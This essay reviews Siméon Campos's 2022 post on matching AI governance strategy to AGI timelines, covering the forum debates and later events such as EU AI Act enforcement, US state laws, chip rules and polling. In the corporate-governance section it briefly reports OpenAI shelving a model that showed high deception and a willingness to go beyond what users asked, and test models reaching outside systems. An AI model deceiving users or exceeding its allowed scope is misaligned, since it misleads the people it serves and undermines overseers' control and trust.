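# Siméon Campos's 2022 post on matching AI governance strategy to AGI timelines

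## What the post claims and how to read its percentages

*AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022) is an essay by Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace about how the expected arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should shape attempts to make it safe. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Campos published the essay on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Campos argues that some kinds of work deserve more effort if AGI arrives before about 2030 and others if it arrives later, and attaches a percentage to each claim.

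A person's AGI timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, properly expressed as a spread of probabilities over years. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, points out that people use "AGI" and related terms, such as "transformative AI" and "superintelligence", in different ways. He defines timelines by the time left until AI has "truly transformative effects on the world". Campos doesn't define AGI precisely, so two readers can accept the same percentage while thinking of different systems.

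AI governance covers the rules, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI, and the work of influencing them. According to LessWrong's *AI Governance* page, its aim is for society at large to benefit from increasingly powerful systems. Campos uses the term broadly, to include activities such as persuading a researcher inside an AI company, recruiting students or joining the civil service.

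### Brundage's case that dates change little

Campos was responding to *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, which Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, posted on the EA Forum on 3 July 2022. Brundage accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, but thought that within a more reasonable range, "the correct actions are mostly insensitive to timeline variations".

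Brundage backed this with a list of things to do as quickly as possible on any timeline. AI researchers needed better norms about what to publish, and developers needed more rigorous ways to assess and manage risk. The organisations building powerful systems had to talk to one another more. Competent, well-intentioned people had to enter companies and governments, serious regulation had to start, and basic safety and policy research had to continue. Much of this work helps with both current and future systems. For example, carefully assessing a current system limits the harm it does now and gives people practice with methods they will need for the next generation. Brundage thought even campaigns to raise awareness needed no forecast, because the AI of 2022 was already alarming enough to persuade a graduate student or a policymaker.

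Experience at OpenAI supported the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues had felt confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this foresight had not helped them prepare very much. Somebody still had to be there to analyse each system as it appeared, coordinate with other organisations and alert the people who had ignored the forecasts.

Brundage also set out what would count against this view. One example was a record of people sensibly changing their plans in response to timeline research, in ways the existing evidence could not have justified. Another was a realistic case of two timelines, both within a reasonable range, that led to substantially different policy conclusions. Brundage would also have reconsidered if timeline research turned out to greatly help other valuable work.

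In the comments, Carl Shulman suggested decisions that might depend on timelines. He argued that some projects, such as funding a leading AI lab, could absorb nearly all the money that effective altruists had, and that doubling the probability of AGI within ten years would justify spending twice as much on them. He also argued that a technology that needs 30 years to take effect is less than half as important to someone whose median date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage replied that a rewritten post would probably mention the expensive projects as a prominent counterexample, but he doubted that they depended on timelines as much as they appeared to. Steven Byrnes later cited Shulman's comments under the LessWrong post *AGI timelines are mostly not strategically relevant to alignment research* to show which policy decisions depend on timelines. John Wentworth replied that timelines seemed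 to matter for buying up chips or chip companies only if AGI was less than about five years away.

A LessWrong copy of Brundage's piece begins "I no longer stand by this post". The EA Forum original has no such note, and the words seem to be from whoever posted the link, so they are not evidence that Brundage changed position.

Campos praised much of Brundage's post but disputed the sentence about insensitivity. He argued that when two timelines differ by more than a couple of years, the right choice of action differs too, although the same gap matters less when AGI is further off. His argument depends on talent being scarce. With enough people, the field could pursue almost every intervention at once, but a person who spends five years preparing for a distant AGI is not preparing for a near one. Brundage and Campos are therefore answering slightly different questions. Every item on Brundage's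 list could be worth doing whatever the date, even if the best place for one more recruit depends on the date. They disagree about how much the date should affect where that recruit goes.

### The sixteen claims

Campos supplied the ideas, the table and the structure of the essay. He explained the ideas to Ace, who wrote the first draft. Campos, Nicole Nohemi and Felicity Reddel then rewrote parts of it. Ace was offering to do the same for other effective altruists who had ideas they had not yet written up. Campos, who posts on the forums as simeon_c, also created the organisations SaferAI and ML for Good.

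Eight of the claims are expectations about what the world will look like when AGI arrives, and eight are strategies. Three of the terms they use need defining. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Corporate governance, as Campos uses the phrase, means safety decisions and practices inside AI companies, and efforts to improve them. Variance is how widely a strategy's possible results spread, from very good to very bad.

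| AGI arrives | Kind of claim | Claim | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 2030 | Expectation | An organisation that is already trying to build AGI will build it | 85% |
| Before about 2030 | Expectation | The supply of compute will still be centralised | 60% |
| Before about 2030 | Expectation | National government policy won't have strong positive effects | 70% |
| Before about 2030 | Expectation | The best strategies will have more variance | 75% |
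| Before about 2030 | Strategy | Promote a security mindset in the companies now developing AI | 85% |
| Before about 2030 | Strategy | Focus on corporate governance | 75% |
| Before about 2030 | Strategy | Target outreach at highly motivated young people and senior researchers | 80% |
| Before about 2030 | Strategy | Avoid publicising AGI risk among the general public | 60% |
| Before about 2030 | Strategy | Beware of large-scale coordination efforts | 80% |
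| After about 2030 | Expectation | Some governments will be in the race | 80% |
| After about 2030 | Expectation | More companies will be in the race | 90% |
| After about 2030 | Expectation | China is more likely to lead than before 2030 | 85% |
| After about 2030 | Expectation | There will be more suppliers of compute | 90% |
| After about 2030 | Strategy | Focus on general community building | 90% |
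| After about 2030 | Strategy | Build the AI safety community in China | 80% |
| After about 2030 | Strategy | Coordinate with national governments | 65% |

Footnotes narrow two of these claims. The one about suppliers concerns the number of firms with more than 1% of their market, so a fall in total chip production would not refute it. "Strong" policy means measures as demanding as forcing AI companies to isolate their best models during training. The word "positive" in the same row seems to be a later addition, since a catalogue copy of Campos's text has only "won't have strong effects". A government that poured money into a dangerous race would have refuted the earlier wording but would not refute the present one.

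The dividing date is approximate. Campos chose 2030 partly because it is easy to remember, and described the two sides as timelines of about 5–10 years and of 15–20 years and beyond. Counted from December 2022, the nearer band runs from late 2027 to late 2032 and the further one starts in late 2037. AGI in 2031 would fall after the cut-off but inside the "short" band, AGI in 2035 would fall in neither band, and AGI in 2026 would come too soon for both. One LessWrong commenter who liked the general approach preferred three bands, of 1–5, 5–10 and 10–20 years. Campos suggested reading the pre-2030 claims as more likely to hold the sooner someone expects AGI. This avoids most of these problems because it treats 2030 as a label for one end of a scale, not as a threshold.

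### What the percentages measure

The percentage attached to each expectation is a conditional probability. The 85% in the top row is the chance that an organisation already at work in 2022 builds AGI, given that AGI arrives before about 2030. Events before then can be evidence for or against such a claim. For example, the 85% would look too high if a company that did not exist in 2022 took a long lead over everyone else. But earlier events cannot settle the claim, because it concerns the situation when AGI arrives. And since AGI will arrive either before or after about 2030, if it arrives at all, at least half of the expectations will never be tested.

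Campos explains in a note that the percentage beside a strategy is the likelihood that the strategy is more promising, or more important, on one timeline than on the other. The 90% beside community building therefore means a 90% chance that community building is worth more in a post-2030 world than in a pre-2030 one. It is not the chance that community building works, or that it is the best thing to do after 2030. Campos adds that community building is promising on shorter timelines as well.

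The two kinds overlap in places. The table lists "China is more likely to lead than before 2030" as an expectation, but it compares two worlds, as the strategies do. A LessWrong commenter read the 85% as confidence that China would be well ahead of the West within seven years, and asked what justified it. Campos replied that the 85% applied only to the comparison, and put the chance of China catching up or pulling ahead by 2035 at about 35%.

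Misha Yagudin objected to the figures on the EA Forum the day after publication. Yagudin wrote that "Build the AI safety community in China" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so it is hard to see what a probability of its being more likely to be true could mean. Treating the figure as a comparison of two probabilities doesn't help much either. Suppose Campos's best guess is that a claim is 60% likely to be true if AGI comes early and 40% likely if it comes late. Campos can be certain that 60 is more than 40, so this reading doesn't explain a figure like 80%. Yagudin accepted that less naive readings would make sense, but thought Campos should have specified one. The figure could plausibly be the chance that the comparison would come out the same way after much more evidence and thought. That would fit Campos's warning that the estimates have "low resilience", meaning that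 new information could easily change them.

Yagudin's last point does the most damage, because it survives any such repair. Even a perfectly clear probability that a strategy does better in one world leaves out how much better it does, and the size of the difference is what somebody dividing up money or staff needs to know. Some invented numbers show why. Take two strategies, and say that a year's work on either produces one unit of good in its less favourable world. Campos is 90% confident that strategy A does 1% better in its favourable world, and otherwise it does the same in both. Its expected value there is

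0.90 × 1.01 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.009.

Campos is only 65% confident about strategy B, but the advantage, if real, is fivefold:

0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 1 = 3.6.

Learning which timeline is right should greatly change how much effort goes into B but barely change how much goes into A. A table in the style of Campos's would show A at 90% and B at 65%, so a hurried reader would wrongly conclude that A depends more on timelines. Coordination with national governments has the lowest percentage of the three post-2030 strategies, but the percentages don't rule out that its value depends most on when AGI arrives.

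The figures also compare each strategy only with itself across timelines, not with other strategies. Suppose one strategy yields 100 units if AGI arrives before 2030 and 90 if it arrives later, while another yields 10 and 5. Both do better in the early case, and the second has a much larger relative advantage there, but the first is the better choice on either timeline. Brundage could therefore accept all eight of Campos's figures for strategies and still hold that the right actions hardly depend on timelines. To meet Brundage's request for substantially different policy conclusions, Campos has to rely on the arguments in the text, which express size mostly in words rather than numbers, such as the suggestion that community building might be more exciting than anything else on long timelines.

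Campos defended the numbers as the better of two imperfect options, because leaving them out would have hidden the confidence behind each claim, and even vague numbers let people disagree more productively. Campos conceded that they also give the claims an air of seriousness that is "not good when the predictions are not actual predictions". Yagudin was sympathetic to using probabilities in general but wanted them attached to more precise questions, because with figures this vague, a reader could understand Campos's "vibes" and hold different ones, yet still struggle to say what the disagreement was about.

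In a similar exchange on LessWrong, a commenter who agreed with the general direction thought that Campos implied more certainty than the subject allowed, and worried that people new to AI governance would change their minds too readily. Campos asked whether the commenter had read the note on how to interpret the figures. The commenter had not, but then said it "clarifies a lot" and urged Campos to put it at the very top. The explanation now appears directly under the table as well as in the note. This addresses the misreading, but the magnitudes are still missing.

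### Reception

Readers mostly liked the essay. It scored 110 on the EA Forum and 65 on LessWrong, where it drew 28 comments. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos's best-known later criticism of AI companies' safety policies, scored 123 on LessWrong. Haydn Belfield called the essay "really useful and interesting" but questioned its treatment of governments. Some commenters objected to the advice against publicity, and others to treating a person's timeline as a single date rather than a spread of dates.

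The warmest praise was for the post's format. One LessWrong commenter had heard people talk vaguely about some of these ideas and was glad to see them made concrete. The commenter was unsure that all the specifics were right, and suggested that a critic could respond with a revised table and defend the changed percentages.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists Campos's essay as relevant past work, alongside *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. MacAskill and Taylor open with the same proposition Campos had put to Brundage, that different strategies make sense on short timelines than on long ones. They then estimate how much good a given effort can do in each case.

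## Companies, governments and chips

Campos argued for working on companies before 2030 partly because so few of them could build AGI by then. He counted fewer than 15 serious candidates, all in the US or the UK. Building very large models takes expertise that companies accumulate over years, much of it in internal code libraries and collections of tricks, so he thought a company starting from scratch was unlikely to catch up within a couple of years. He ranked OpenAI and DeepMind first, followed by the big American technology companies and then recently founded labs such as Adept, Inflection and Cohere.

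A list that short lets a small group of advocates approach each company in turn. Campos wanted them to promote a "security mindset", so that developers would voluntarily do things that make AGI less dangerous. He thought it would be a huge win if any researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or Google Brain started taking the risks seriously. That researcher would probably work more on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and less on making systems more capable. If their employer then built AGI first, that AGI would more likely be safe. Advocates could also press a company to start an alignment team or to spend more on the one it had. Campos thought that OpenAI and DeepMind already cared more about safety than Meta or Amazon, and that some governance staff at the top labs would use good ideas if somebody supplied them.

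Campos thought the same work would achieve less after 2030, because more than 50 companies could be in the race by then. Winning over any one of them would matter less, and they would find it harder to agree.

His ranking does not mention Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The omission is a mistake in the ranking but not in the 85% claim, since Anthropic was already building large models when Campos wrote. One of his footnotes explains how such a company could succeed, noting that senior researchers from leading labs had founded Adept and Cohere and taken their expertise with them. He expected startups like these to reach the frontier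 in at least one subfield but to lack the money and compute of OpenAI and DeepMind, though Anthropic did get the money.

If expertise can leave with a few employees, the list of candidates is less stable than Campos suggests in his main argument. A LessWrong commenter doubted that OpenAI and DeepMind were far enough ahead to justify ignoring startups. Campos agreed that smaller companies were also worrying if progress depended mainly on scale, and that some could become serious contenders. Advocates following his advice would have to keep revising the list, and in 2022 they could have missed one of the companies that mattered most.

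### Why governments come later

Campos's main point about national governments is that influencing them takes time, because advocates have to raise awareness and shift public opinion before politicians respond. He thought the US mattered most, because few policies could do much about AGI without it. He also expected the US government to address existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, only with strong public support. Such a large shift in opinion probably takes more than seven years, which is too long if AGI arrives before 2030.

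On longer timelines, governments have time to realise how powerful AGI would be, and their defence agencies may try to build it. Someone who joins the civil service, enters politics or becomes a recognised expert could then have some influence over what governments do. Regulators would also have time to write standards and set up audits without loopholes. Campos was less sure of this last advantage because, if China were leading by then, regulators might have to rely on the "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere follow EU rules because they want to sell in the EU. He did not trust this effect to work.

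One LessWrong commenter expected governments to still be just as slow and incompetent in 2040, and imagined a bill that would give half its money to artists who had lost work to image generators, write insurance rules for self-driving cars and set up a committee. Campos replied that a government could have a large effect with a crude plan, such as giving more money to the leading labs or putting them at the centre of a Manhattan Project. The commenter thought the money would buy only a little more compute, and doubted that the labs would want to join such a project or that any modern government could run one.

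Campos's reply supports his forecast that governments will be in the race, but it barely supports his advice to coordinate with them. A government that can only give money to the leading lab would bring AGI closer, which Campos considered harmful.

### What counts as strong policy

Campos's 70% forecast about national policy depends heavily on what he meant by "strong". His example was a policy that would make companies "airgap and box" the best models during training, which means disconnecting their computers from outside networks and restricting what the models can reach. In the comments he added a second example, a rule requiring developers to train or test every model in a prescribed way. He thought any regulation would have to be about this demanding to reduce existential risk even a little.

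Campos probably added "positive" to the claim later because of an exchange with Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy. Belfield agreed that a government programme on the scale of Apollo was unlikely before 2030, but argued that states can direct a technology without building it themselves. In the late 1990s and 2000s, people expected the private sector to lead in cyber weapons. Defence contractors and criminals did much of the development, but states funded and directed a lot of it. Belfield attributed all the largest attacks, including Stuxnet and NotPetya, to states, and thought AI could go the same way before 2030.

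Campos expected any government influence of this kind to be bad by default, because a state would probably fund a lab to move faster than China. In a later reply he added a word to his forecast, making it "no strong [positive] effect". The revised forecast is compatible with harmful influence, but it is a weaker reason to neglect governments, since preventing a harmful policy can be as valuable as winning a good one. Campos partly conceded this. He thought the best anyone could probably do in national policy was to stop governments from doing bad things, which would be "really good if it's a big risk", or to get them to do mildly good things.

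Campos also proposed a test based on whether a national government would spend more than $1 billion in a single year on a collaboration with a lab to accelerate AGI research. If Belfield thought this more than 50% likely by 2030, Campos would lean towards keeping a significant share of the field's resources in national policy, at least in the UK and the US. Belfield would probably have given meaningful collaboration a probability above 50% if AI came close to a substantial leap in capabilities, but did not expect AI to get that far by 2030.

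Capabilities have moved faster than Belfield expected. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reports that AI agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. But a government can pay AI companies a great deal without passing Campos's test. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The contracts total less than $1 billion, and the department wanted AI for national security work, which is different from paying a lab to reach AGI sooner. Such contracts fit Belfield's picture of states steering private developers better than Campos's test.

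Belfield's other example was the draft EU AI Act, which already listed requirements for general-purpose AI, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Companies would have to test models for safety before deployment. Rules on training would be harder to write, but Belfield found them plausible if training runs became much larger and more consequential. Belfield also pointed out that governments already regulate biological experiments.

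Campos answered with a rough model of how national governments behave. In his model, officials can be ambitious on subjects that nobody is watching, but when many people care about a subject, they do the least that will satisfy voters and the main interest groups. He expected AI to be a subject that many people care about. This is hard to reconcile with the post, where the US needs strong public support before it will act. The two claims are consistent only if moderate public interest produces weak laws and overwhelming support produces strong ones. In that case, advocates who win over part of the public could make things worse before they make them better. Campos made an exception for the EU, which he thought was less tied to voters' daily worries. He thought the EU might plausibly do something ambitious, but doubted that the US would copy it or that EU enforcement would remove the worst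 risks from British and American companies.

### The laws of 2026

The EU now has the most extensive powers of any government discussed here. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The law firm WSGR gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and uses its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

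The first serious test of these powers concerns the stage of development Campos cared about. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal EU investigations could open in December or January. By 6 December the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether it covers the incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption protects this work, the Act cannot do what Campos's example requires, because a rule about isolating models in training has to apply before a company has anything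 to sell.

Stricter requirements are still possible under the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make legally binding. If a company promised to isolate its models during training, the Commission could in principle enforce that promise. This would come close to meeting Campos's standard, but it would apply to only one company at a time and would depend on the EU, which he had already treated as an exception.

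The American state laws require less. *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (2026), describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). These laws make it easier for outsiders to see what companies are doing, and the audits may catch companies that break their own rules. But they don't meet Campos's standard, because they let companies decide how to contain a model. His claim is also about national policy rather than state law.

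The federal proposal nearest to his example came from Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI to a pending bill and have a committee take it up in September. That month, Lehane was still urging Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned, and wrote that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

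So far Campos looks too pessimistic about how fast governments can act and roughly right about how much they will demand. Less than four years after the post, the EU could fine developers and three American states had passed laws. One LessWrong commenter had warned that policy could change rapidly if AI systems suddenly got better at acting on their own, or if power-seeking systems caused incidents. The commenter wanted people in government ready to advise when that happened. Campos considered lowering his 70% in response, but kept it because he thought a 30% chance of strong effects was already high for something that required so many conditions at once. Much of what the commenter described has happened since. Lehane writes that OpenAI now supports some state bills it had not endorsed before, because of the recent jump in capabilities. None of these laws is a strong national law, but one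 before 2030 looks more likely than Campos's argument about slow policy cycles implies.

### Chips

Campos expected compute to stay centralised before 2030 (60%) because chip factories and the machines inside them are so expensive that few firms can enter the market. He expected more suppliers later (90%) because everyone had realised how important compute would be. The Chinese government was trying to build its own supply chain, and startups such as Cerebras were trying to enter the market. When there are few suppliers, advocates can also approach each one, for example to encourage chipmakers to build in safety mechanisms that limit or record how customers use the hardware.

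A LessWrong commenter pointed out that building governance mechanisms into chips would be slow. Engineers would first have to develop the mechanisms, and governments would have to require them. Even after manufacturers had added them to their newest chips, it would take several years for those chips to make up most of the world's compute. The commenter also saw a conflict with the rest of the post, because compute governance probably needs governments, and Campos expected them to contribute little.

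Campos agreed about the delay for measures that require substantial hardware changes, but replied that monitoring large training runs does not need new chips. This answers the objection about time, but monitoring still needs governments, because somebody with legal authority has to make companies report what they are training. Campos argued that international coordination on compute would depend on a couple of people in each government, and that changing their minds is very different from changing national policy.

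The latest American chip rule lends this some support. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issued it as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act without first collecting public comments. A few officials can therefore change chip policy without a long campaign. The US had also restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, two months before the post. Campos mentioned those controls only as an obstacle for Chinese developers, but they show that the US will intervene in AI for national security reasons, whatever the public thinks about existential risk.

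The November rule is national and binding, and it may have large effects. It still falls short of what Campos meant by strong policy, because it controls who can use the chips and sets no safety conditions for training. It might reduce risk by slowing Chinese developers, but American companies can train models as they did before.

### Whether companies act without being forced

Another LessWrong commenter thought Campos had separated corporate governance from government too sharply. The commenter argued that companies usually adopt costly safeguards because a powerful state makes them a condition of selling in its market, or threatens fines and prison, rather than because activists ask. In the commenter's view, asking might work at a well-funded lab that did not yet need to make a profit, but not at the average startup, which has a strong incentive to skimp on safeguards.

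OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of this view. On 7 August the company announced it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own safety framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and continued to hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also isolated risky research more strictly from the internet and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. It acknowledged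 "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The stricter isolation resembles Campos's example of strong policy, and a company began introducing it within weeks, which supports his view that companies can move faster than legislatures. The episode is weaker support for the outreach he recommended, because OpenAI attributes the slowdown to a security incident and its own evidence about Astra. Advocates may have helped earlier by persuading people at the company to write a framework that required a response, but the episode does not show whether they did.

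The law also played some part. In May OpenAI (2026) had published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The company says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so legal pressure does not explain everything it does. But it can revise those practices, and they do not bind its competitors. Lehane argues that technical work inside individual labs will not be enough and asks for mandatory national rules. A company that has accepted costly delays has an obvious interest in its rivals facing the same ones, which is also a reason to expect voluntary restraint to be fragile without a law.

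Campos told critics that he had not meant people to drop national policy. He thought too many people were working on it and too few on corporate governance, which left the field badly placed if AGI came before 2030. The commenter who wanted states to force companies to act thought too few people in effective altruism worked on national policy as a way to improve the less responsible companies. Neither had figures, and when Campos asked whether anyone had mapped who was doing what in AI governance, the commenter did not know of a good map.

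Campos's later work draws on both approaches. His organisation SaferAI grades AI companies on how well they manage risk and has contributed to technical standards for the EU AI Act. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he criticised companies' voluntary safety policies for leaving out basic parts of risk management. He still tries to change what happens inside companies, but now uses public grades and legal standards as well as the persuasion he emphasised in 2022.

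## Whom to persuade: the public, researchers, students and Chinese developers

If AGI was coming before 2030, Campos recommended that advocates approach senior researchers and highly motivated young people, but not publicise AGI risk to the general public. If it was further off, he preferred recruiting more broadly, starting with students, and building contacts in China.

### The case against publicity

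The advice about the public has the lowest figure of the eight strategies in Campos's table, at 60%. He argued that it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful. An advocate who convinces a defence minister that AGI could overpower humanity also suggests that a country controlling it could overpower its rivals. Campos thought governments had a worrying record of ignoring the dangers of powerful technologies, so a public campaign might bring them into the race sooner. On longer timelines, governments would probably notice AGI's power anyway, so advocates might as well make sure they also heard about the risks.

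Campos made an exception for cases where governments are already discussing AGI. In those cases, he thought it was probably good to talk about accidental risks, in which a system does harm that its developers did not intend. Because alignment is complicated, he wanted advocates to use a medium that conveys as much of the complexity as possible, and he thought films were promising.

Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who was about to publish a book about AGI risk, strongly disagreed, though he admitted the book might bias him. He quoted Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the nation leading in AI would rule the world, and argued that anyone able to play a role in developing AGI was already trying. He therefore thought publicity would reveal little to them and could do some good. In his view, people tend to dismiss a risk they have seen only in science fiction, and researchers who make AI more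 capable are seen as heroes as long as everyone thinks the country with the best AI wins. If most people saw strong AI as a threat to their children, he argued, safety work might become "cool" and blindly scaling up models "uncool".

Campos replied that most powerful people were not trying at all. He said that very few people at an industry conference two months earlier had known about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that the largest training runs cost no more than about $200 million, while a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI and bring it much closer within a couple of years. He thought it was 50% likely that Emmanuel Macron would already be racing if he deeply understood what AGI would change. Haydn Belfield agreed with Campos and added that Putin had been encouraging schoolchildren to study science and had since done little to lead in AI.

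Campos also doubted that the public could learn enough to help. He argued that climate change is easier to explain, yet many people who worry about it concentrate on recycling and organic food. He expected AI researchers in San Francisco to care what their peers thought was cool and to ignore everyone else. He urged von Wendt to write for scientists rather than the public, and to talk to people in industry and policy before publishing.

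Von Wendt answered that nobody can keep the two audiences apart, because journalists read scientific papers and simplify them for everyone else. Von Wendt added that alarming books and articles were already in circulation, and that progress in AI was making people interested in AGI whatever anyone said about its dangers. Von Wendt's *VIRTUA* (2023) appeared on LessWrong on 12 January, about three weeks after the exchange began. Introducing the story under the pen name Olsberg, von Wendt recalled that an earlier novel about an out-of-control AI, published in 2007, had become a national bestseller, though that book doesn't seem to have started an AI race.

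Campos's last argument in the exchange, which was better than his first, was that a government can accept the warning in full and race because of it. The government may reason that China is developing a bad AGI, so it should develop a safe one first. Officials who mainly fear misuse have a good reason to want AGI before their enemies get it, and Campos expected this to be the usual reaction because misuse is much easier to understand than an accident. Officials who understand accidents may still believe they would be more careful than anyone else. This overconfidence is a problem for Campos's own exception, because a government that already knows about AGI can be told about accidental risk and still race.

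### What greater awareness led to

The exception applied within a year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the US, China and more than twenty other countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. Campos had told von Wendt that ChatGPT and the releases of 2023 might make nearly everyone who mattered aware of AGI. Even if his advice about publicity was right in December 2022, it was out of date by the end of 2023.

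The advice is also in tension with his view that the US will take strong measures only with broad public support, because somebody has to build that support. Campos could hold both positions because he expected a big shift in opinion to take more than seven years, so publicity before 2030 would risk starting a race without producing a law in time. If opinion can shift faster, the case against publicity is much weaker.

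Public concern about AI rose very quickly at first. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2022. The figure was 52% in 2023 and again in June 2026. Among adults under 30 it kept rising, from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. But these people may be worried about their jobs, since 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

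Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the risks Campos meant. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Less than four years after Campos wrote, the poll found the kind of support he thought the US government would need. A single poll can't show how much opinion has changed since 2022, or how many of these people would base their vote on the issue.

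Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing it. Campos was therefore right that misuse is the easier fear to grasp, but that fear hasn't made the public want to race. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach, and only 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority supported stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. In a poll by the advocacy group America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible did rise after participants considered the threat of Chinese leadership, but only to 33%.

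The Trump administration has reacted much more as Campos feared. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the US could not stop because China would carry on. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes his aim of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and reports his promise to protect the interests of all Americans. Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

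Five days earlier, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. A voluntary accord is roughly the minimal response that Campos's model of government predicts.

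Other politicians took the warnings as a reason to stop. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders drafted a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Its first finding is that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to ask for one. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban, which Congress has not passed, would cover AGI as Campos uses the term.

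Awareness has therefore come with both restraint and racing, but it is hard to say how much publicity contributed to either. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, comes close to Campos's argument. Marcus thinks that warnings of imminent AGI gave those companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that their models were vital to the nation. His main example is a dispute in which Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones with no human in the loop, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI instead. He says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggression. Von Wendt's explanation fits at least as well, because by then officials could see for themselves what the models did. Without the warnings, governments would probably still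 have wanted the technology, and they might have heard less about why to be careful with it.

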